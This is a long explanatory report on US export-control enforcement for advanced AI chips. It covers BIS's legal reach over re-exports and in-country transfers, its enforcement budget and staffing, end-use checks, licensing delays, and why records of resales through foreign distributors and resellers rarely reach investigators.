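# Can the US Bureau of Industry and Security Trace AI Chips Through Multi-Country Supply Chains?

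## What does BIS do, and how does US law follow a chip abroad?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, licenses and polices exports of "dual-use" items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Its rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), set out which items need a license, and for which countries, users and uses. They cover aircraft parts, machine tools and hard disk drives, as well as the processors that companies use to train and run AI models. The American company Nvidia designs many of these processors.

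AI chips often pass through server makers, distributors and resellers in several countries before anyone uses them. US export rules depend on where a chip ends up and who uses it there. BIS can enforce those rules only if it can find out both, sometimes after the chip has changed hands abroad more than once.

### Why the United States controls AI chips

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security's most recent chip rule, explains that large amounts of computing power can train and run models that support military and intelligence work, such as the design of more effective weapons, coordinated cyber-espionage and disinformation. (Following an executive order, the rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".) The same chip can serve a hospital, an online shop or a weapons laboratory, so an inspector who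 opens the crate cannot tell from the contents alone whether the shipment is lawful.

The controls have changed several times since they began:

- In October 2022 BIS imposed China-wide license requirements on advanced AI chips and tightened its controls on chipmaking equipment, changes that the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) later revised.
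- In October 2023 it adjusted the performance thresholds that decide which chips need a license and, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, added measures against circumvention.
- In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it.
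- In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licenses to sell certain chips, such as Nvidia's H200, to buyers in China, and began to review applications case by case, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* sets out.
- In November 2026 it added license requirements for five countries with a high risk of diversion, Singapore among them, and for data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

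The last of these steps addresses diversion, which means sending a controlled item to a user, use or country other than the one authorized or declared.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a long expansion of the controls since 2022, "albeit in fits and starts". The January 2026 change eased the controls but did not lighten the enforcement work, because licenses under that policy carry conditions on customer screening, security and remote access, and somebody has to check that buyers meet them. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* states that more licensed trade will take more resources to monitor.

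### One chip, sold three times

A license is BIS's permission for a transaction that the rules otherwise forbid. Whether a sale needs one depends on the item's classification, the country of final destination, and the end user and end use. Advanced AI chips fall mainly under category 3A090, and computers that contain them under 4A090. Many items covered by the EAR need no license for most buyers.

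Sales to some buyers require a license almost regardless of what they order. The Entity List is BIS's list of foreign organizations to which sales of controlled items need a license, which BIS usually refuses. In April 2024 it included nearly 800 Chinese parties, according to *Statement of Kevin J. Kurland* (2024), a senior BIS enforcement official's testimony to a Senate subcommittee.

An invented case shows how these rules fit together. A distributor in California sells one advanced AI chip to a data-center company in Singapore, which sells it to a trading firm, also in Singapore. The trading firm ships it to a laboratory in Shenzhen, in mainland China. Nobody applies for a license.

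| Sale | Legal name | License needed before November 19, 2026? | License needed since? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California distributor to Singapore data-center company | Export | Ordinarily no | Yes, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States |
| Data-center company to Singapore trading firm | In-country transfer | Ordinarily no | Yes, with the same exception |
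| Trading firm to Shenzhen laboratory | Re-export | Yes | Yes |

An export is a shipment out of the United States, and a re-export is a shipment of a US-controlled item from one foreign country to another. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* defines an in-country transfer as a change in end use or end user within the same foreign country. If a new company starts using a chip that stays in the same rack, a transfer has taken place, and there may be no shipping record of it.

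Under the older rules, only the third sale breaks the law, when the trading firm sends the chip to China. That sale happens outside the United States, between two foreign companies, and the California distributor may never hear of it. (The AI Diffusion Rule had imposed a worldwide license requirement, but BIS did not enforce it.) Under the November 2026 rule, the first sale breaks the law because the distributor needed a license for Singapore and did not get one.

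"Ordinarily" in the table covers several assumptions, and changing any of them moves the violation to an earlier sale. Suppose the data-center company belongs to a Chinese group. According to Bureau of Industry and Security guidance (2026), sales of these chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China have required a license since November 17, 2023, even if the company itself is elsewhere. (The requirement also covers Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo.) The California distributor would then have broken the law by shipping to Singapore, and it would have had to find out who owned its customer to know that. An Entity List customer would raise the same problem.

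The distributor may instead have planned the whole route from the start. BIS's definition of an export in the EAR treats an item that will pass through one country on its way to another as an export to the final destination. A shipment from California to Shenzhen through Singapore is therefore an export to China from the moment it leaves California, even if the box is addressed to Singapore.

Other people in the chain can be liable too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 736* lists ten general prohibitions, and the tenth forbids anyone to buy, sell, finance, store, transport, use or service an item knowing that a violation involving it has occurred or is about to occur. This covers a freight forwarder in Singapore who knows of the plan to divert a chip, and a technician who later repairs the chip knowing that it reached Shenzhen illegally. It also covers a distributor that knew of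 the diversion or was aware that it was highly probable, but not an honest one deceived by its customer.

### Why a reseller in Singapore falls under US law

The trading firm in the example is a foreign company selling goods it owns to another foreign company, but the United States claims authority over the sale because of the chip. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance on reexports* (2015), an American item stays under the EAR "regardless of how many times it is reexported, transferred, or sold". Each new owner takes on the EAR's obligations.

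The rules cover items of American origin. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734* also covers foreign-made goods if controlled American content makes up more than a set share of their value, usually 25 percent. For some sensitive items, any amount of that content is enough.

Neither test would reliably cover an AI chip designed in California and fabricated in Taiwan, as many are. For these chips, BIS relies on foreign direct product rules. According to BIS, an item made abroad can fall under the EAR if it is the direct product of specified technology or software, or if it comes from a plant that is itself such a product. Fabricators rely heavily on American design software and manufacturing equipment, so the rules apply to chips that have never been in the United States. The rule for advanced chips covers destinations worldwide, and BIS kept that scope when it repealed the AI Diffusion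 Rule.

If a Singapore trading firm ignores these rules, BIS can fine it, add it to the Entity List, or issue a denial order, which cuts it off from American exports. These threats matter much more to a company that wants to keep buying American technology than to a shell company that was set up for a few deals and can be replaced with another.

The legal claim follows a chip automatically from owner to owner, but BIS learns where the chip is only if someone reports it or goes to look. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of technical methods for policing AI hardware, observes that the 2022 and 2023 controls depend on someone being able to verify the end user after the sale and detect diversion through third countries. The controls do not provide a way to do either.

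### Who does the looking

Several agencies share the work, and each sees a different part of the chip's journey.

BIS licensing officers review applications and decide whether to approve them and on what conditions. They see a transaction only when someone applies, and smugglers do not apply. In the example under the older rules, nobody had to apply for the first two sales, so the officers would have had nothing to review until the trading firm asked permission to ship to China.

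BIS's enforcement arm, Export Enforcement, employs analysts and law enforcement agents. The analysts check license applications against intelligence and other sources, choose targets for checks abroad and, according to Kurland, propose the overwhelming majority of names for the Entity List. The agents investigate, and can inspect dual-use goods anywhere in the United States, detain shipments, order the return of some that have already left, issue administrative subpoenas and arrest suspects. They also visit companies and universities to warn them about diversion, since a seller who notices something odd about a customer may be the first person able to stop a sale.

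Abroad, BIS depends on its export control officers, who are stationed in foreign cities and often cover several countries each. In April 2024 their posts included Singapore, Hong Kong, Taipei, Beijing and Dubai. Their main job is to conduct end-use checks, which are visits or inquiries to confirm who has an exported item and what they use it for. Officials can conduct a check before BIS issues a license, to see whether the buyer exists and could plausibly use the goods, or after shipment, to see whether the goods are at the location listed in the paperwork.

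An end-use check needs the host government's cooperation, and it covers one place at one time. An officer who visited the Singapore data center after the third sale would find the chip gone, but the visit would not show that it was in Shenzhen. When BIS cannot confirm that a company is legitimate, it can put the company on its Unverified List, which bars sellers from using license exceptions (standing permissions for sales that would otherwise need a license) and requires them to keep extra records. If the check still does not take place, BIS's next step is to put the company on the Entity List.

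Customs and Border Protection, part of the Department of Homeland Security, works at the American border, where exporters must clear their shipments. Its officers could in principle stop the chip as it leaves California, but not at the second or third sale, because the chip doesn't pass through an American port in either. Homeland Security Investigations, the department's investigative arm, works with BIS agents and the FBI on smuggling cases.

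Several agencies help enforce US export controls, although GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes Commerce as having exclusive responsibility for investigating violations and enforcing the EAR and the 2018 law behind them. Only the Justice Department can prosecute, and agencies work many cases jointly. BIS and Justice lead the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which in 2024 had agents and prosecutors in 17 places around the country. Homeland Security runs a center to keep more than 20 federal agencies from interfering with one another's export cases.

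### Civil penalties and criminal prosecution

A case can be civil, criminal, or both at once. BIS handles civil cases and can impose fines and denial orders itself. The Justice Department handles criminal cases, which require evidence that the accused acted knowingly or willfully and can lead to prison sentences.

In April 2023, the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million, the largest purely civil penalty in BIS history as of Kurland's testimony. Seagate had kept shipping millions of drives to the Chinese company Huawei after a foreign direct product rule required a license for those sales, though its two main competitors had publicly stopped. BIS also imposed a five-year denial order but suspended it, so it can cut off Seagate's export privileges if the company breaks key terms of the settlement. A manufacturer that sells around the world may fear losing those privileges more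 than paying the fine.

Civil penalties can apply to transfers that never cross a border. In January 2026 a European company paid $1.5 million because its Chinese subsidiary had transferred chipmaking items within China to a factory on the Entity List.

In a criminal case, Jonathan Soong, an employee of a NASA contractor, received 20 months in prison in April 2023 for sending aeronautics software to a Beijing university despite knowing it was on the Entity List. In July 2025, an American supplier of chip-design software agreed to a $95 million administrative penalty and $45 million in forfeitures to settle with both agencies over exports to another Chinese organization on the list.

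The United States depends on another government's police to enforce criminal charges against someone abroad. In December 2023 the Justice Department charged a Belgian, Hans De Geetere, with exporting military-grade technology to China and Russia. Belgian authorities arrested him, and the United States put him and his companies on the Entity List the same day.

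## How large is the enforcement unit, and how much work does it face?

In fiscal 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026), BIS's enforcement arm, Export Enforcement, had a budget of $122 million, 299 funded positions and 25 officials overseas. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, gave these figures to a House committee in July (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). These resources have to cover every item under the EAR, not only AI chips.

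Kessler told the committee that "our enforcement resources are spread too thin". Peters, who heads the unit, had said much the same to a House subcommittee in February, adding that the volume and complexity of violations "plainly outpace" the unit's resources (*Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, 2026). Both men were asking Congress for money, but the unit's caseload supports their case.

### The budget

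| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole bureau | $191 million | $191 million | $235 million |
| Enforcement unit | $86 million | $87 million | $122 million |
| Enforcement's share | 45% | 46% | 52% |

The fiscal 2024 figures come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), and the bureau's fiscal 2025 total follows from Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025). The $235 million for fiscal 2026 comes from Torres's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026). The White House's Office of Management and Budget indirectly confirms that figure by describing the fiscal 2027 request as $215 million above the 2026 level.

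Congress added $44 million to the bureau's budget in fiscal 2026, including about $35 million for enforcement. The administration had requested a total of $303 million for the bureau, including $192 million for enforcement. Enforcement received about a third of the increase the administration had sought for it.

BIS may have had less to spend in fiscal 2025 than the table shows. In March 2025 the White House withheld $20 million that Congress had designated as emergency funding, about 10.5 percent of the bureau's budget, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. Senators from both parties objected.

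### Funded positions and actual employees

GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) counts 403 funded positions (jobs Congress has paid for, whether or not they are filled) at BIS in fiscal 2013 and 585 in fiscal 2024. Over the same period, the bureau's funding roughly doubled, which was a 52 percent increase after inflation.

Much of that growth had little to do with tracing exports. Of the 182 new positions, 104 went to an office that BIS set up in 2022 to keep foreign adversaries' technology, such as Chinese software in cars, out of American supply chains. Export Enforcement grew from 171 positions to 247, and Export Administration, the licensing unit, grew from 217 to 218.

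At the end of fiscal 2024, 52 of BIS's 585 positions were vacant, leaving about 533 employees. By April 2026 the bureau had 101 fewer employees than in 2024, a fall of 19 percent, according to federal personnel data in Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a reprinted Bloomberg News investigation. The two counts are consistent, since 101 is 19 percent of about 533. They suggest that BIS had roughly 430 employees in the spring of 2026, not many more than the 403 positions it had in 2013.

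In a Senate Banking Committee letter (2026), Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, cites GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2026) for a loss of "roughly 20%". That figure covers the whole Commerce Department, which also includes the Census Bureau and the National Weather Service, though it happens to be close to the bureau's own 19 percent.

Many of the staff who left wrote rules or reviewed licenses. Bloomberg found that nearly a fifth of Export Administration's 218 employees had left, including at least 15 licensing officers and the director responsible for semiconductor licenses. Ten of the unit's 12 most senior roles had changed hands since the start of 2025. About half of the supply-chain office's roughly 85 people had also left, and an office that worked with allies on export controls was empty. A person familiar with the bureau's operations told Bloomberg that many of those who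 left were disgruntled and did not want to change how they worked.

Departures from those two units would account for most of the 101, so the enforcement unit probably lost fewer people. This inference is rough because the 101 is a net figure, and new hires in one unit could offset losses in another.

The bureau has since given the enforcement unit priority in hiring. The unit's funded positions rose from 247 in fiscal 2024 to 299 in fiscal 2026. Bloomberg's source said BIS aimed to have 100 more staff across the bureau by July 2026. In testimony that month, Kessler gave the number of positions but not how many BIS had filled.

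Even with a full staff of 299, only some of the unit's employees would be investigators. In 2025, when the unit had about 250 positions, around 150 of its staff were criminal investigators. Others are analysts, and a small office enforces a separate law against joining foreign boycotts.

### Eleven, twelve or 25 officers abroad

Counts of BIS's overseas staff differ, partly because some include an analyst in Ottawa. BIS's budget request gave 12 officers overseas in 2025, while *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33* (Kamlager-Dove, 2026), a House Democrat's proposal to expand the program, counts 11 for the same year. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Officer (ECO) Program* page lists the analyst as well as 11 export control officers: two each in Beijing and Frankfurt, and one each in Hong Kong, Taipei, Singapore, New Delhi, Dubai, Istanbul and Helsinki.

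Kessler's figure of 25 enforcement officials is harder to reconcile with these numbers. BIS had requested money in fiscal 2026 to add 18 officers to its 12, and Congress funded part of the wider expansion. The 25 are most likely the overseas posts funded in fiscal 2026, including some new ones. Kessler gave the figure in the same passage as the 299 positions and did not say how many of the 25 officials were already working abroad. His term "enforcement officials" may also include analysts, although *More Guards, No Guides*, a law firm's commentary published by Mondaq, treats the planned overseas expansion as an increase in export control officers.

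BIS has been adding officers abroad for several years. An archived BIS page from December 2020 lists seven officers, who covered 43 countries. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Era for Export Enforcement Likely to Endure, Official Says* later reported 11 officers in nine locations, after BIS opened posts in Taiwan and Finland.

Each export control officer still covers a large area. The bureau lists its single officer in Singapore as the contact for Malaysia and Australia as well. These officers are BIS special agents, so when the bureau sends one abroad, it must either replace that agent at home or have one fewer investigator in the United States.

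### The workload

| | 2013 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| License applications processed | 24,782 | 37,943 | over 45,000 | about 30,500 |
| End-use checks | 1,033 | 1,509 | over 1,440 | 1,840 |
| Shipments detained | – | – | over 700 | 705 |
| Seizures | – | – | over 2,600 | 232 |
| Criminal convictions | – | – | – | 65 |

The 2013 and 2023 figures come from GAO, and the 2025 figures come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Annual Report to Congress*. The 2024 application count comes from Kamlager-Dove, and the other 2024 figures come from BIS's budget request. Most of the figures are for fiscal years, but the 2025 application count is for the calendar year, and the 2024 count appears to be as well.

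The table's 2024 license count and its seizure figures need caution. Bloomberg's sources said that BIS processed roughly 25 percent fewer licenses in 2025, which would imply about 41,000 in 2024 rather than 45,000. The annual report might have settled this, but it was still missing in July 2026, when Warren asked BIS for it. Seizures fell by more than 90 percent in a year when detentions hardly changed, and BIS gives no reason for the drop in either document. A change in what the bureau counts as a seizure seems more likely than a collapse in enforcement, so the two seizure figures are not reliable evidence of a trend.

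The 1,840 end-use checks in fiscal 2025 took place in 73 countries, up from 60 the year before. Only 54 were pre-license checks, and the rest came after shipment. The unit also issued 455 warning letters and completed 53 administrative cases.

The clearest sign of overload is the caseload, which BIS put at an average of 23 cases per field agent in its fiscal 2026 budget request. Elsewhere in the request, BIS gives 26 cases plus 19 leads. Agents doing similar work at the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations typically handle 6 to 10 cases. BIS says the heavy load keeps its agents from addressing many potential violations at all.

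If each of the roughly 150 investigators carried 23 cases, the unit would have had about 3,450 open cases. In fiscal 2025 it obtained 65 convictions and completed 53 administrative actions, for a total of 118. The gap between 3,450 and 118 suggests that a new lead about a chip reseller has to wait behind many other cases. It is not a failure rate, because an export case can take years and many end without charges for good reasons.

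AI chips are only one part of that line, so agents have to divide their time between chip cases and other work. None of the first ten convictions on BIS's list for fiscal 2025 concerned AI chips. The ten included cases involving firearms and drones sent to Mexico, aircraft parts for Venezuela, a precision grinding machine for Russia, toxins and chemicals for China, and false paperwork in a stolen-car scheme. The bureau was also working on chip cases at the time, and it describes its 2026 case against three people linked to the server maker Super Micro as the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever.

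BIS's leaders prefer to cite penalties, which rose from about $16 million in calendar 2024 to $324 million in 2025. Peters notes that the unit brought in far more during fiscal 2025 than its $87 million budget. These totals are a poor measure of how much diversion the unit finds, because a single company can account for most of the money. A settlement with the chip-design software supplier Cadence made up $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties that year.

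### Checks per officer and applications per check

BIS says export control officers made about 88 percent of the fiscal 2025 checks. That averages about 147 checks for each of the 11 officers, or roughly three a week, on top of their work with foreign governments and companies. Agents based in the United States also travel to make checks in countries that no officer covers.

Three checks a week seems manageable if each is a short visit to one address, but much less so if each involves matching the serial numbers in a large data center against a list. The average does not distinguish between these two kinds of check, or show how many visits concerned AI chips or how the officers divided their time among countries.

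BIS processed about 17 license applications for every end-use check in 2025. For pre-license checks alone, the ratio was about 565 to one. The first ratio does not give the share of licensed sales that BIS checks, because one application can cover many shipments, officials can check goods that needed no license, and the counts of applications and checks cover slightly different twelve-month periods.

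The ratio also leaves out the sales most relevant to smuggling, such as the three in the California-to-Shenzhen example, because they would not appear among the 30,500 applications. A better measure would compare checks with the number of controlled chips or servers shipped to each country.

By GAO's figures, end-use checks rose by 46 percent between 2013 and 2023, and enforcement positions rose by 44 percent between 2013 and 2024. The unit made about six checks per position at both the start and the end of the period.

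The workload could have grown despite that steadiness, because BIS can record only the checks its staff had time to make. The count would rise with staffing even if suspicious shipments grew much faster. BIS's responsibilities have expanded since 2013. It took over export controls on many firearms in 2020, and in 2022 it added broad controls on Russia and the first of the AI chip rules. GAO found that the bureau's workload data did not include how long each task takes or how many people it requires, and BIS has no long-term workforce plan to supply that information.

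### Slower licensing

BIS took an average of 62 days to process a license application in calendar 2025, up from 38 days in fiscal 2023. *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* (Timura and Toussaint, 2026) describes processing times as the longest in more than 30 years. Chip companies waited an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025 for exports to allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, according to data the Semiconductor Industry Association collected from its members.

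Warren blames the delays on the current leadership and lost staff, but the timing only partly supports this. According to the annual report, the average had already reached 60 days in 2024. On those figures, nearly all of the increase came before the change of administration and before most of the departures.

An average of completed applications can hide a backlog, however, because it leaves out pending ones. Bloomberg reported that BIS told licensing officers early in 2025 to stop processing applications, and that the pause lasted months. That summer, a US official called the backlog the longest in more than three decades, according to Maritime Professional. BIS also processed 20 percent fewer applications in 2025 than its yearly average for 2019 to 2023, by Warren's calculation.

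Staff losses are one of several possible causes. People familiar with the bureau told Bloomberg that Kessler insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every license, whereas his predecessors rarely got involved in individual applications. The person who defended the bureau denied that closer control had caused a backlog, and pointed to a 43-day government shutdown and a 15 percent fall in applications. BIS notes that its 62-day average is well within the 90-day legal benchmark.

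Slow licensing mainly hurts companies that follow the rules, but losing licensing staff can also slow enforcement. Before agents can obtain a warrant or prosecutors can file charges, an engineer in Export Administration often has to determine whether the item needed a license. In its fiscal 2026 budget request, BIS counted 33 technical staff doing this work for about 150 investigators, and it asked for 19 more to keep up with the agents it hoped to hire. The same unit will have to handle any rise in applications from the license requirements BIS introduced in November 2026.

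Export Enforcement relies on tips from exporters, and its relations with them may also have weakened. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) finds that the Commerce Department is engaging less with industry as it emphasizes enforcement. BIS did answer 35,516 phone and email inquiries from exporters in fiscal 2025, about 4,800 more than the year before, but answering questions is a narrower service than visiting companies.

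Some of the slowdown seems to be due more to policy than to a shortage of staff. BIS added 465 names to the Entity List in 2023 and 142 in 2025. It then added none between October 9, 2025 and Warren's letter in late July 2026. Warren cites a Reuters report that the bureau held off listing more than 100 companies that officials had already flagged as security risks. If the report is accurate, staff had done at least part of the work and their superiors chose not to act on it.

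CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026) reports a similar accusation about chips, made by former Commerce officials in November 2026. They alleged that the department failed to act on evidence of smuggling, and they described "chaos" and "micromanaging" under Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. If the allegation is true, more agents would not have helped in those cases, because the department already had the evidence.

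## Why is the trail lost after the first sale?

Every company that buys or sells an AI chip keeps some record of the deal. Once the chip is abroad, different companies in different countries hold those records, and BIS rarely receives them. To follow one server to its final owner, an investigator may have to ask each owner in turn who bought it next, and any of them can lie.

### From a Taiwanese factory to a data center

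Nvidia designs its chips, but other companies manufacture them. Typically, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates the processor and packages it with memory, and another contractor mounts it on a circuit board. A server maker, such as Super Micro or Dell, then installs several chips, often eight, in a server. Much of this work happens in Taiwan, so a finished server can go to a customer in Southeast Asia without entering the United States.

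Some users buy directly from Nvidia, and others buy from a server maker. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), a guide to ways of checking who has exported chips and where, also describes a longer channel through a few large distributors, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics. These distributors rarely sell to end customers. They supply resellers, which are smaller firms scattered around the world. A chip that goes through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller is sold at least four times before anyone uses it, compared with once when the user buys directly from Nvidia.

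The table follows a hypothetical server through the longer channel to an illegal sale. Nvidia is the only company involved that has its headquarters in the United States.

| Handover | Records of it | Who holds them | What BIS receives without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip manufacturers to server maker, in Taiwan | Chip serial numbers, orders, delivery receipts | Nvidia in California; the other companies in Taiwan | Ordinarily nothing |
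| Server maker in Taiwan to distributor in Singapore | Server serial number, invoice, air waybill, customs declarations | Both companies, the airline, two customs services | A license application, since November 2026 |
| Distributor to reseller, within Singapore | Invoice, delivery note | Both companies | A license application, since November 2026 |
| Reseller in Singapore to data-center company in Malaysia | Invoice, air waybill, customs declarations, end-user statement | Both companies, the airline, two customs services | A license application, since November 2026 |
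| Data-center company to a buyer in China | Perhaps only messages and a bank transfer | The two parties and their banks | Nothing |

An air waybill travels with air freight and describes the goods and the parties, and a bill of lading does the same for sea freight. An end-user statement is the buyer's signed account of who will use the goods and for what. BIS may receive it with a license application, but otherwise it stays in the seller's files.

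Nvidia and the server maker are most likely to know which chips are in which server. Later paperwork may identify only the server, or just a model and a quantity. If a trader takes the chips out and sells them separately, investigators can no longer use the server's serial number to trace them.

### What exporters file when goods leave the United States

If the server leaves from an American warehouse instead, BIS gets a much better record. The exporter or its agent must file Electronic Export Information before the shipment departs, using the Automated Export System, a federal database open to BIS, the Census Bureau and Customs and Border Protection. BIS's *Part 758* requires this filing for any export that needs a license application and for most other goods worth more than $2,500 in a single product category. An AI server costs far more than that.

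The filing lists the names and addresses of the parties, a description of the goods, their quantity and value, and either a license number or the reason none is needed. When AI hardware falls under another export category, such as encryption equipment, the exporter must begin the description with ".z", which lets analysts find those shipments in the database.

The rules require serial numbers for certain firearms exports but have no general requirement for AI chips. A filing can therefore record the sale of 100 servers to a distributor in Singapore without listing their serial numbers. If one of those servers later turns up in Shenzhen, BIS cannot find the right filing by searching for its serial number. It has to ask the manufacturer which customer bought the server, then ask that customer what happened to it.

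Even an American seller may know little about a shipment from its own warehouse. In what BIS calls a routed export transaction, the foreign buyer hires an American freight agent to handle the export. If the buyer agrees in writing to take responsibility for licensing, its agent becomes the legal exporter and decides whether the shipment needs a license. The seller must still pass on any information it knows would affect that decision.

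The filing is also only as accurate as the information the filer received. BIS holds the filer responsible for the truth of its statements unless it can show that it reasonably relied on someone else. Morrison Foerster describes smuggling cases in which the defendants allegedly declared AI chips as "adapters" or listed freight forwarders as the final recipients. An analyst who searched for AI servers would miss the shipments declared as adapters.

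### Shipments between foreign countries

A re-exporter does not have to make this filing. BIS's *Part 732*, a step-by-step guide to the EAR, says that re-exporters and firms exporting from abroad may skip the steps on export filings, recordkeeping and the destination control statement, an export-control notice that goes on the invoice and shipping papers. The filing system also accepts filings only from people who are in the United States at the time. When a server goes from Taiwan to Singapore, or from Singapore to Malaysia, the local customs services may hold a declaration, but BIS gets nothing comparable unless the sale needs a license.

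Matt Borman, who worked at BIS for more than two decades, described this gap in Export Compliance Daily's *Former Official*. Until George W. Bush's second term, BIS lacked good information even on what left the United States under its own licenses. Companies use only about half of the licenses BIS approves, so approved applications are not a reliable record of what they shipped. Borman called getting data on actual exports "a huge inflection point" and said the next one would be knowing what leaves third countries and where it goes.

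The November 2026 license requirement fills part of the gap in the five countries it covers, which Morrison Foerster lists as Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Sales there to users headquartered in the United States are exempt, but sellers must still report them. BIS should now learn about many honest resales in those countries that it would have missed before, though not about resales by sellers who ignore the rule. A resale within Germany or Japan still needs no application unless the buyer or the use triggers one.

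BIS can also ask for records afterward. BIS's *Part 762* requires companies to keep contracts, correspondence, financial records and other papers for five years. The five years restart with any later re-export, transfer or diversion that the company knows about, but an exporter who never learns of a resale has no record of it to keep. As with the export filing, the required records include serial numbers for firearms but not for chips, though a seller must keep an invoice that happens to include a chip's serial number.

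These duties are weaker abroad. If a company in California refuses to hand over its records, BIS can issue a subpoena and the Commerce Department can ask a federal court to enforce it. For people outside the United States, the rule provides only that those who must keep records "shall produce" them on request. The rules are also less clear about which foreign resellers must keep records. *Part 762* covers people abroad if another provision of the EAR requires them to keep records, while the step-by-step guide lets re-exporters skip its recordkeeping step.

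A chip can reappear when it breaks and its owner asks the manufacturer to repair it. The request may give the manufacturer a serial number and an address it has never seen before, and BIS tells companies to treat doubts about an item's license history as a warning sign before they service it. But an owner in China can use a local repair shop instead. BIS also lets companies outside the firearms trade throw away warranty certificates.

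### What a seller has to know

A company that lawfully sells a chip is liable for the chip's later diversion only if it had "knowledge" of the diversion. BIS defines the term to include "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". An investigator can infer that awareness from evidence that someone consciously disregarded facts or willfully avoided learning them. NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a New York University law blog, says the high-probability test targets "willful blindness" and has been part of the EAR since 1996. US anti-bribery law has used the same test since 1988 for bribes paid through agents.

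In practice, a seller's duty to investigate depends on red flags, which are signs that a customer may be planning an illegal diversion. BIS lists more than two dozen, such as a customer who has little business background, offers cash for a very expensive item, or gives a freight forwarder as the final destination. BIS also gives the example of a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers.

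If a seller sees no red flags, it may generally rely on what the customer says without verifying it. If it sees one, it must ask about the end use, the end user and the final destination. It can proceed if the answers explain the red flag. Otherwise it should drop the sale or take the matter to BIS, usually by applying for a license. A seller that goes ahead with an unexplained red flag risks being found to have known about the violation.

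BIS also warns companies not to "self-blind", for example by having the sales team tell customers not to mention where the goods are going. Deliberately avoiding bad news does not protect a company from liability, and BIS usually treats it as a reason for a harsher penalty. One employee's knowledge can count as the company's, so a firm cannot escape liability by keeping its salespeople and compliance office apart.

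In its guidance, BIS pays particular attention to sales through distributors. One red flag is uncertainty about the ultimate owner or user, for example when a distributor without a factory orders chipmaking equipment that the supplier would normally install for the end user. BIS says the concern is greatest for items whose users the seller would typically know, including advanced computing items. A server maker that receives a large order from a distributor may therefore have to ask whom the servers are for. The distributor can settle the question by naming a plausible data center, and the guidance does not require the server maker to visit it a year later.

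The red flag on distributors can lead an exporter to inquire past the immediate buyer, but it applies at the time of the sale, and a good enough answer ends the inquiry. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, a brief by C4ADS, a research group that works from public records, therefore overstates the general duty when it states that BIS regulations require exporters to trace end users down the supply chain.

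Sellers have to check who owns their customer because the license requirement covers subsidiaries of Chinese companies. BIS reaffirmed that requirement in May, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). But sellers learn nothing about a customer's own customers by checking its parent company.

### How a chip reaches China through honest sellers

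Suppose the sellers of the server in the table got any licenses they needed. The server maker checks the distributor, a large company that it has supplied for years. The distributor checks the reseller, which has an office, a website and a history of orders. The reseller checks the data-center company, which provides a lease, a signed end-user statement and a believable story about its clients. Then the data-center company sells the server to a buyer in China. Only that last seller has clearly broken the law, and each of the other three has a file showing that it asked reasonable questions.

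The evidence that would have exposed the plan may have existed, but split among separate companies. A bank could see that the money came from a company in China, a freight forwarder had an address that was not a data center, and the reseller knew that the customer had declined installation. A single company with all three facts would have had serious red flags to resolve. BIS's guidance combines what employees within one firm know, but not what separate companies know, and competitors seldom share customer files.

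This defense does not work for everyone who claims it. A reseller that sells hundreds of servers to a company with no data center has probably ignored something obvious. But to prove that, investigators need evidence of what the reseller knew when it made the sale, and much of that evidence is likely to be abroad.

### 1,200 servers and 423 sales

The number of sales grows quickly as the channel branches. Suppose a server maker sells 1,200 servers to three distributors. Each distributor supplies 20 resellers, each reseller has four customers, and a quarter of those customers each resell their servers to two more companies.

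| Stage | Sales | Servers in each sale |
|---|---|---|
| Server maker to 3 distributors | 3 | 400 |
| Distributors to 60 resellers | 60 | 20 |
| Resellers to 240 customers | 240 | 5 |
| 60 of those customers to 120 new owners | 120 | 2 or 3 |
| Total | 423 | |

If each of the 423 sales produces a purchase order, an invoice, a transport document and a delivery receipt, there are 1,692 documents. Suppose the companies are in 12 countries, with all three distributors outside the United States. US export filings cover three of the sales, or less than 1 percent, if the servers leave from California, and none if they leave from Taiwan.

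The numbers in this example are invented, and real channels are less regular. Some distributors sell most of their stock to a few big customers, which makes tracing easier. Others sell to traders who resell the same servers several times, which makes it harder.

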